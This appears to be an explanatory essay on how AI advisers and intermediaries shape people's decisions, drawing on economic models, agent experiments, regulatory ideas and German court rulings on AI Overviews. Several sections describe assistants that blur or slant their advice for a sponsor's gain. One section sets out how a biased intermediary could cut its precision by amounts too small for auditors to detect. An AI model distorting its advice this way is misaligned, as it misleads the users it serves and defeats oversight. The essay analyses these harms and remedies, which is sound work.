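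The objection about general knowledge mainly affects how large the danger is. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a case where machines add some general knowledge without human effort, as they can in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though better advice still reduces it. In the example, if machines add 0.5 units of accuracy per cohort, about a tenth of what people add when the AI's accuracy is 1.0, the payoff at an AI accuracy of 2.0 settles at 0.66 instead of zero. This is still below the 0.71 available at accuracy 1.0, so the case for a cap survives, but even a small contribution from machines keeps the loss modest.

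The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. The model predicts this kind of decline. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, or used the time they saved on harder problems whose solutions they do share. If people generally redirect their effort this way, the main mechanism fails.

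Kallel and El Louadi also argue that AI advice would become less reliable as general knowledge declined, because AI learns from what people know. The baseline equations hold the AI's accuracy constant. If accuracy fell instead, the worse advice would hurt people directly but also give them a reason to study again, which could slow or stop a collapse.

### When patients lose and doctors gain

In the previous model, the losses fall on later cohorts. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that accurate advice can also make a single decision worse.

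In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 to the 30% of patients with a mild condition, 3 to the 10% with a severe one, and −3 to the remaining 60%. The doctor can run tests, which cost more the more they reduce her uncertainty. An AI then starts to flag every severe case, for free and without error.

| | No AI | AI flags severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the treatment decisions | 0.364 | 0.300 |
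| Cost of the doctor's tests | 0.244 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Before the doctor had the AI, the same tests helped find both severe and mild cases. Now the AI finds the severe ones. Among the patients it doesn't flag, one in three has the mild condition, and treatment would harm the other two. Testing only to find the mild cases is not worth the cost, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of these patients. The average value of treatment decisions falls by 18%.

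Whether this counts as harm depends on who pays for the tests. A decision-maker who pays for them and benefits from the decision is better off with the AI, as the last row shows. The doctor's patients are worse off because the savings go to someone else. Chen and colleagues prove that, with the standard measure of information costs used here, the decision's net value (its value minus the cost of information) never falls. They also give an example with a different measure in which both the decision's value and its net value fall.

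The loss occurs only in some kinds of decision. With just two possible states, such as a good or a bad restaurant, free advice never lowers the average value of the decision. Under the same standard costs, free advice is also harmless when the task is to put each case in the right category and every correct answer is worth the same. Chen and colleagues do find a loss of only 0.6% in an example with three urgent categories and a routine one, where advice draws attention toward the routine cases.

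The AI's advice does damage when it is good enough to stop the doctor from testing but not good enough to replace the tests. Either more precise or less precise advice would solve this problem. With a complete diagnosis for every patient, the doctor's decisions would be worth 0.6. If the AI gave the full diagnosis in at least 22% of cases, chosen at random, and only the flag in the rest, patients would do better than with no AI.

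### How a mediator's noise can make an adviser more candid

Noise has a different use when the two sides' interests conflict. In the earlier bicycle example, the right amount to spend could be anything up to $1,000. A shopping assistant whose objective was for the buyer to spend $100 too much could credibly send her only two messages, and her expected loss was 0.0308.

Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, put a neutral mediator between the two sides. The assistant reports to the mediator, which sends the buyer a message according to a rule that everyone knows. Under the best rule, the buyer's loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for any bias *b* up to half the range, which is 0.0300 at *b* = 0.1.

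The following rule achieves it. The assistant reports "up to $40", "$40 to $320" or "more than $320". The mediator passes the report on, except that one time in 126 it sends "up to $40" whatever the report was. About 16% of the "up to $40" messages are therefore false, and the right amount in those cases averages $520. Across all "up to $40" messages, true and false, the right amount averages exactly $100, so the buyer spends $100. She spends $180 after "$40 to $320" and $660 after "more than $320".

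Without the false messages, she would spend $20 after a low message. If the assistant knew that the right amount was $30, it would want her to spend $130, so it would send the middle message, which gets her to spend $180, instead of the low one. The noise raises her spending after a low message to $100, which is closer to $130 than $180 is, so the assistant tells the truth. With this noise, truthful reporting is its best choice whatever the right amount is, so a third credible message becomes possible.

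A formula shows why no mediator can do better. Whenever the assistant reports truthfully and the buyer follows the message she gets, her expected loss is (*b*(1 − *b*) + *k*)/3, where *k* is the assistant's loss when the right amount is zero. When they talk directly, she spends $150 in that case and the assistant wants her to spend $100, so *k* is 0.05² = 0.0025 and her expected loss is 0.0925/3, or 0.0308. With the mediator, she spends exactly $100, so *k* is zero, the lowest it can be, and her expected loss is 0.03.

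| Bias | Her loss in direct talk | Her loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 |
| $100 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| $200 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| $300 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| $500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of $100, the mediator reduces her typical error only from $176 to $173. It helps more when the bias is large enough to make direct communication useless, as in the fourth row. The assistant gains as much as she does, because its expected loss always exceeds hers by *b*².

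The arrangement is fragile because, once the assistant has reported, the person the mediator is helping would do better to see the original report. If she could get it from the mediator, the assistant would expect that and stop telling the truth. The mediator must therefore be able to withhold the report from her.

### What a firm's AI tells two managers

A firm's own information can also make people less candid. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) studies two regional managers who must each increase or reduce activity. Each privately knows which direction suits her region and whether she favors a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. The firm's AI has information showing how large the adjustment should be. It makes an announcement, the managers send each other reports through the AI, and then each manager acts.

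In one of the paper's examples, the firm wants an adjustment of size θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 1.01 to 1.35. One type of manager wants θ + 1 and the other wants θ − 1. Each manager puts 80% of the weight on her own target and 20% on matching her colleague.

A manager with the weaker preference may claim the stronger one because her colleague moves only part of the way toward her stated target. The false claim raises that target by 2. If θ is close to 1, her true target is close to zero, and the claim would pull her colleague too far. Once the managers expect θ to be above 1.2, the false claim benefits her. Reports about preferences are then no longer credible, but the managers can still tell each other which direction suits their regions.

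The firm can prevent some of this by being vague. If its AI makes the same announcement for every θ between 1.10 and 1.30, the managers who hear it expect 1.2 and remain honest. The table compares four announcement policies with saying nothing. The figures come from applying the paper's formulas to its example and are in thousandths of the model's units of loss.

| What the AI announces | Firm's gain | Average manager's gain |
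|---|---|---|
| The exact size | 0.1 | −23.5 |
| One message for 1.10 to 1.30, exact otherwise | 2.6 | −4.6 |
| One message for 1.06 to 1.34, exact otherwise | 2.2 | 0 |
| One message for 1.05 to 1.35, exact otherwise | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The firm prefers the second policy. Both the firm and the managers do better under it than if the AI announced the exact size, but the managers would prefer that the AI announce nothing. Knowing each other's preferences is worth about five times as much to the managers as to the firm, because it lets them accommodate wishes that the firm does not share. If the firm needed the managers' consent to use the AI, it would have to make the announcements even vaguer, as in the third row.

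Once managers put more than about 41% of the weight on matching each other, the firm has no reason to be vague. It no longer wants them to learn each other's preferences, because they would accommodate each other too much. It therefore announces the exact size, and both the firm and the managers do better than if it had said nothing.

### Lost insurance

Precise information can hurt a group even when everyone is honest and learning takes no effort. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) explains how early news can destroy insurance.

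Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of their harvests will fail, with equal chances for each. The successful harvest will be worth 100 and the other nothing. Each farmer values an income of *y* at √*y*, so both dislike risk. If they agree beforehand to share, each gets 50 for certain, which they value at 7.07. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so one farmer gets a value of 10 and the other gets zero, for an average of 5.

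A partly accurate forecast does part of the damage. If it correctly predicts which farmer will be unlucky 70% of the time, the farmers can still insure each other at fair prices, but the farmer predicted to be unlucky can secure only 30, while the other gets 70. The average value is then 6.92, and it falls to 6.32 at 90% accuracy.

The harm depends on the forecast arriving before the farmers have signed a contract and having no practical use. If a warning let the unlucky farmer save more than about 17 of the 100, both farmers would prefer in advance to have the perfect forecast, even without insurance.

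### Signals that everyone watches

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) concerns people who want to be right but also want to match one another, like investors guessing what other investors will do. Each person sees a private signal and a public signal that everyone shares. The public signal also helps them predict what everyone else will do, so they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it misleads all of them in the same direction.

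Let private signals have an accuracy of 1, in the sense of one divided by the variance, and the public signal an accuracy of *P*. If people put weight *r* on matching others, their expected squared error is

(*P* + (1 − *r*)²)/(*P* + 1 − *r*)².

At *r* = 0.75, this gives:

| Accuracy of the public signal | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
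| 4 | 0.22 |

A weak public signal raises the error by a third, and it does net harm until it is half as accurate as the private signals. Many readers took the paper to mean that central banks should reveal less. In a 2006 comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con*, Lars Svensson argued that the model mostly supports the opposite conclusion. Making a public signal slightly more accurate does harm only if its accuracy is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) times that of the private signals, a multiple that is never more than one-eighth. A public signal at least as accurate as the private ones is always better than none.

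The model also assumes that society gains nothing when people match one another. That assumption fits investors trying to outguess the market better than it fits colleagues who need compatible plans. An AI summary that millions of people read is also a kind of public signal. The original warning would apply to it only if readers cared a great deal about matching one another and knew much more about the topic than the summary tells them.

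### Language-model agents that know too much about each other

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied what language-model agents knew when they traded with each other. They tested ten models, using copies of the same model on both sides of most trades, and told each agent to maximize its own gains. With *coarse* information, an agent knew only rankings, such as which of two goods its partner valued more. With *full* information, it also knew the exact values. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the largest possible total gain.

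| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading two goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trading two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the first four rows, the models that were already finding nearly all the gains did worse with full information, while the two that were missing many gains did better. Exact values help an agent find a good trade, but they also show it how much it can demand from its partner. When the second agent had more room to take gains from the first, full information led GPT-6 Sol to make more counteroffers that took more for one side while shrinking the total. The average number of these counteroffers rose from 0.63 to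 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gains rose by 11 percentage points, and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named a single, final price. The auction matched the right buyers with the right sellers almost every time. But with full information, sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so many trades that would have benefited both sides did not happen.

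Full information worked better in other settings. With ten goods to trade, where worthwhile exchanges are harder to find, it raised total gains for nine of the ten models. When agents bargained over the price of a single good and could exchange six messages, seven of the ten models scored better with full information on a measure that combined reaching a deal with splitting the gains evenly.

Erdogan and colleagues also gave four of the models a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximize the total gain. It proposed a trade of two goods, which went ahead only if both agents accepted. When the agents negotiated directly in these markets, all four models did better with coarse information than with full information. The mediator did best with full information and came close to the largest possible gain, because it had no side to favor. But with less information, direct negotiation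 beat mediation, since the agents could learn about each other by talking. The comparison covers only 30 markets, all chosen to give one agent more room to take advantage of the other, and the two setups differ in their instructions and conversation rules as well as in who gets the information.

A second experiment, reported in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play six games for 20 rounds. It varied the number of links between agents from 0 to 90, where each link let one agent see another's past choices.

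In one game, each agent could contribute up to 20 units to a shared pool. Each unit returned 0.5 to the contributor but 5 to the group, so every agent was tempted to let the others contribute. The group did best with no links between agents. When agents could see others giving little, they gave less themselves. Links also tended to lower total payoffs in a game about avoiding a crowded bar, and in one where contributions produced a return only above a threshold. They tended to help, or made no difference, in the three games where copying others served the group.

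In the threshold game, the effect of more information depended on how much the agents already had. Total payoffs fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to as much as 3,572 between 55 and 70 links, and dropped to 2,793 with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that links spread free-riding but also help the group reach the threshold. In all three games where links did harm, the worst arrangement of 40 links split the agents into two tight groups joined by a single bridge.

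The contrast between the two sets of games has a *p*-value of 0.05, the lowest possible when comparing three games with three others. All the evidence comes from a single small model. A link shows agents what others did but does not make a signal about the state more precise, so the experiment is better evidence about whether agents should watch one another than about how accurate an intermediary's messages should be.

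### Whose objective chose the noise

A company that blurs its assistant's answers to sell more could defend itself with any of these arguments. The amount of noise does not show whether the defense is sound. In the example with the two managers, the biased firm would use one message for 1.10 to 1.30, which is less vague than the range of 1.05 to 1.35 that the managers would choose.

Bias does not always lead to harmful noise. A mediator that shared the shopping assistant's bias would choose the same noise as a neutral one, because the assistant and the buyer gain equally from it. But the seller in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, whose objective diverges from the buyer's, designs a test that leaves the buyer no better off than with no information.

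One way to judge a rule for adding noise is to ask whether the people it affects would accept it before they knew the state or their own position. The buyer would accept the mediator's occasional false messages, and the farmers would accept receiving the forecast only after they had signed a contract. The diners who started from a public belief of 0.65 would reject the biased intermediary's cut in precision, because it made wrong choices more likely and gave them nothing in return.

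Each user would want AI advice more accurate than the cap allows, because the benefit of her studying goes mostly to later cohorts. The cap therefore has to be imposed by someone who acts for all cohorts. An AI company earns its money from the current cohort, so if it voluntarily made its advice less accurate, it would probably not be doing so to protect general knowledge.

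## What could make AI intermediaries more precise?

A company has little reason to give up distortion that earns it money, so pressure to be more precise usually has to come from rivals, regulators, auditors or courts. Whether that pressure works depends on which of the company's incentives it changes.

### Rival assistants

Gentzkow and Kamenica extended their model of the seller's test to several senders, who choose their tests at the same time. Each sender can add to what the others reveal but can't remove any of it. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, explain why full disclosure is then an equilibrium. If one sender already tells the diner everything, another can't change her choice by withholding information.

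There may be worse equilibria, however. Suppose 60% of restaurants are good and two assistants each earn a commission whenever the diner goes. If both say nothing, she always goes. Neither gains by telling her more, because information could only lead her to stay home. The same could happen with a hundred assistants earning the same commission.

Collina and colleagues work out when competition helps in every equilibrium. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) the payoff of provider *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that, for every action and state,

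|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

No provider has to share the user's objective, as long as the providers' biases roughly cancel out. The user gets within 2ε of the payoff that a perfectly aligned assistant would give her, provided that such an assistant could lead her to her best action.

The main example is a doctor who consults medical assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is right for half of patients and drug B for the other half. The right drug is worth 1 to the patient, and the wrong drug is worth 0. Each assistant's payoff is the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If only A's assistant existed and the doctor prescribed A by default, the assistant would do best by saying nothing, and half of patients would get the wrong drug.

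With both assistants, the bonuses always add up to 2, so their average payoff is the patient's benefit plus 1, and ε is zero. If some patients still get the wrong drug, the average payoff is below 2, so at least one assistant gets less than 2. If that assistant revealed everything, every patient would get the right drug, and it would get 1 plus half of its bonus, for a total of 2. It therefore gains by revealing everything, so no outcome with wrong prescriptions is stable.

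This fails if the maker of drug B has no assistant. It also fails if some patients need no drug at all, because both sponsors gain from hiding that, so their biases no longer cancel. Shopping assistants that all earn money from purchases might compete hard over which phone to recommend without any of them telling a buyer to keep her old one.

In the herding model, a rival intermediary with the opposite interest would help make signals more precise. At a public belief of 0.65, blurred signals send every diner to the first restaurant. An intermediary paid by the restaurant next door could provide a perfect signal at a cost of 0.15, which would give it a 35% chance of winning every diner.

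Biases might also cancel by chance if providers all aim for the user's objective and miss it in different directions. With two actions and two states, Collina and colleagues' formula gives just over 1,000 as the number of providers needed for 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.05. The formula is conservative, but it assumes that providers' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on much of the same text.

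Their experiments with language models mostly test this second route. They asked one model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 rewordings of the same prompt, then looked for the weighted combination closest to the judgments produced by the original prompt. The combination's error was about 52% lower than that of the best single rewording. For film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, although a simple average did worse than the best single version. The reworded prompts don't have sponsors, and these are average errors, whereas the theorem requires a small error for every possible outcome.

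In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user never did worse than the theorem guarantees, and adding a second provider usually helped her a lot. But the theorem assumes that she knows how each assistant behaves, questions them all and draws the right conclusions. The same guarantee holds in a less demanding version, in which she tests the assistants and then uses only the best one. An employer choosing which assistant to buy could do this more easily than a single diner could.

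### Advisers who allow for a client's AI

People may average the advice they get. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser, human or AI, who expects this and wants the client's decision to be as close as possible to a target. The client may also consult a personal AI, and the adviser can predict its answer by asking the same tool. The client averages her initial view and the recommendations, weighting each by how much she trusts it, and does not suspect that the adviser has adjusted the advice.

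Suppose the adviser wants her to save $500 a month, which is also her initial view, and the AI will suggest $400. She trusts the adviser as much as herself and the AI twice as much as either. Let *x* be the chance that she consults the AI, and *t* the AI's weight divided by the combined weight of the adviser and her initial view, here 1. The adviser's best recommendation exceeds $500 by the $100 gap between the target and the AI's figure, multiplied by

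2*xt*/((1 − *x*)(1 + *t*)² + *x*).

| Chance that she consults the AI | Adviser recommends | Decision without the AI | Decision with the AI | Typical distance from $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 | $500 | – | $0 |
| 50% | $540 | $520 | $460 | $32 |
| 67% | $567 | $533 | $467 | $33 |
| 90% | $638 | $569 | $485 | $26 |
| 100% | $700 | – | $500 | $0 |

The adviser's loss peaks when two-thirds of clients use the AI, because a single recommendation has to serve both users and non-users. When all clients use the AI, or none do, the adviser knows which kind of client it faces and can hit the target exactly.

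Whether clients lose depends on whether the adviser or the AI is right. If $500 is the right amount, even an honest adviser has a reason to exaggerate, and clients without the AI save too much. If $400 is right and the adviser earns more when clients save more, the AI helps those who consult it. When half of clients use it, those clients save $460 instead of $500, but the adviser's exaggeration raises the others' savings to $520. Once everyone consults the AI, the adviser recommends $700 and all clients save $500, as they would without the AI. An accurate second opinion therefore protects clients only if they allow for the adviser's response, or if something limits how far the adviser can exaggerate.

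Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people, who received preset numbers labeled as advice from different sources. Participants shown two AI recommendations gave weight to both and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. A simple policy of exaggerating in the direction opposite to the personal AI's error made their final forecasts more accurate on average, though some error remained. Exaggeration can therefore steer real people's forecasts, though here the aim was to help them.

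### Charges and minimum precision

Arghal and colleagues leave regulation to future work, but their theorem on biased intermediaries implies that one natural remedy, charging the intermediary in proportion to how far it moves precision from the baseline, would fail. The theorem covers any cost that starts at zero and rises smoothly at a steady or falling rate, so it still applies with this charge added. When the public belief is at or just below the baseline precision, the intermediary can make diners ignore their signals by lowering precision only slightly, so it would pay almost nothing.

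Beliefs can easily end up there. With a baseline of 0.7 and an even starting belief, one good signal raises the belief to exactly 0.7. Cutting precision to 0.699 then keeps every later diner coming. Even if changing precision cost 50 per unit, a hundred times the usual figure, the cut would cost the intermediary 0.5 in total after discounting, while leaving precision alone would cost it about 2.3 in lost diners. The crowd is wrong 30% of the time with the cut and about 16% without it. If the cost per unit rose further, the intermediary could make the cut smaller.

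A fixed charge for any cut in precision, however small, does stop the blurring. In this example, if the intermediary loses 1 for each diner who stays at home, a charge of 0.28 per diner is enough at every belief above 0.5. The theorem does not cover fixed charges, so this figure comes from comparing the costs directly. A ban on going below the baseline would also work, but the regulator would have to know the baseline, and a company could get around the ban by training a less precise assistant from the start.

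An intermediary can get around both rules with a tiny increase in precision, as in the earlier example of a slightly better-informed first diner. If the belief is even and she gets a good signal of precision 0.701, everyone after her goes too. Applying the fixed charge to increases wouldn't prevent this, because the intermediary would pay it for only one diner instead of all. The charge would also discourage the large increases that help diners.

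Publishing earlier recommendations would make small changes much less useful to the intermediary, because even weak signals would add up. To stop the belief from moving, the intermediary would have to send pure noise, which means a cut of 0.2 for every diner. A charge proportional to that cut would be substantial. But publishing personalized recommendations can reveal a lot about the people who received them.

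Proportional charges may also work better when diners are real people rather than perfect Bayesians. If diners give their own signals double weight, the intermediary must cut precision from 0.7 to about 0.6 to make those with a belief of 0.7 ignore bad news. At a charge of 11 per unit, that cut would cost the intermediary more than losing every diner.

### What an auditor would have to measure

To measure precision, an auditor needs questions with known answers and readers whose conclusions can be checked. Small cuts in precision are very hard to detect this way. The table shows how many independent cases an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from a known baseline of 0.7, at the usual significance level.

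| Precision after the cut | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.65 | 680 |
| 0.69 | 16,600 |
| 0.699 | 1.6 million |

An auditor would have to measure precision separately for popular and unpopular products, and know which of them earn the company money. Average precision can mislead, because a biased intermediary's increases in precision when beliefs are unfavorable may offset its cuts when beliefs are favorable. Watching what diners do would not help, because a herd that depends on the intermediary making information less precise looks the same as one that formed naturally.

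Auditors also need records of what the system told people. In Information Age's *Court holds Google liable for inaccurate AI Overviews*, Simon Newcomb, a partner at the law firm Clayton Utz, points out that an AI system may answer the same query differently each time. So a plaintiff would struggle to prove that other users saw the same text. If companies had to keep their AI systems' answers, along with the instructions and sponsorships in force at the time, auditors and courts could check them.

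Telling users how precise the system is would not stop the blurring in the herding model, because diners in that model already know the precision. Disclosing who pays the intermediary is more useful to someone who would otherwise take its recommendation at face value.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already requires traders who show consumers search results to clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever the technology, which could cover a chatbot's list of suggestions. It is less clear that a single recommendation during a conversation counts as a search result. Disclosure may not change much, since labels and a warning had only a small and statistically uncertain effect in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

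### Separating advice from payment

A stricter rule would stop the intermediary's income from depending on what users choose. In the herding model, a biased intermediary would then gain nothing by changing precision, so it would leave precision at the baseline. With a starting belief of 0.65, the long-run chance of a wrong choice would fall from 35% to 21%.

An altruistic intermediary would do even better, because separation removes the reason to distort information but doesn't provide a reason to improve it. Someone would still have to pay for better information, such as a subscriber who can recognize it.

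Separation also requires more than placing ads in a box next to the answer. The sponsor must have no influence on the questions the assistant asks, the instructions it follows or the rewards used to train it. Even if a company finalized the answer before any part of the system learned who was advertising, a model trained on advertising revenue might still favor answers that attract expensive ads. A proper test of separation would therefore have to cover training as well as the finished answers.

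### Liability for false answers

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two local publishers in its AI Overviews. According to Sonntagsblatt's *Landgericht München*, the Overviews had linked the publishers to fraud and subscription traps after mixing information about them with information about disreputable companies.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice limits the liability of ordinary search engines because they only help people find other people's content. The Munich judges decided that this limit does not cover AI Overviews, which summarize and assess search results in their own words. These Overviews also contained claims that did not appear in the results. The judges rejected the idea that Google could not check its summaries, since it could at least compare them with the pages they were based on.

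The order is a preliminary injunction and was not final when the court announced it. On 11 June, Google said it was reviewing the decision, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The next day, Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that the company would appeal, but the other coverage does not confirm this. Reports also differ on the legal reasoning. Most describe false factual claims, but Haufe's *Google ist für KI-generierte Texte unmittelbar verantwortlich* explains that the court treated the text mainly as an opinion and held Google responsible for it as Google's own.

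Liability of this kind gives a company a reason to check its claims, but also to make fewer of them. If a company could be sued because its assistant wrongly called a phone waterproof, it might have the assistant say that the phone "may suit outdoor use," which is safer for the company but less useful to the buyer. The publishers could sue because the Overviews named them. Someone who bought the wrong phone because a summary left out a defect would need a different legal claim, and might never learn about the omission.

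Rival sellers are more likely to notice a slanted recommendation, but they may not be able to sue over it either. kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* summarizes a Berlin ruling on AI search results about imitation perfumes. The court found no trademark infringement and rejected the unfair-competition claims because the parties were not competitors. If other courts reason the same way, a seller that loses customers because of a biased assistant may have no claim under unfair-competition law.

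Newcomb told Information Age that Australia's consumer law, which prohibits misleading statements in trade, might be more useful than defamation law for challenging inaccurate AI Overviews. Such a law could in principle cover true statements that create a false impression, which were the most harmful kind of misleading language in tests by Liang and colleagues.
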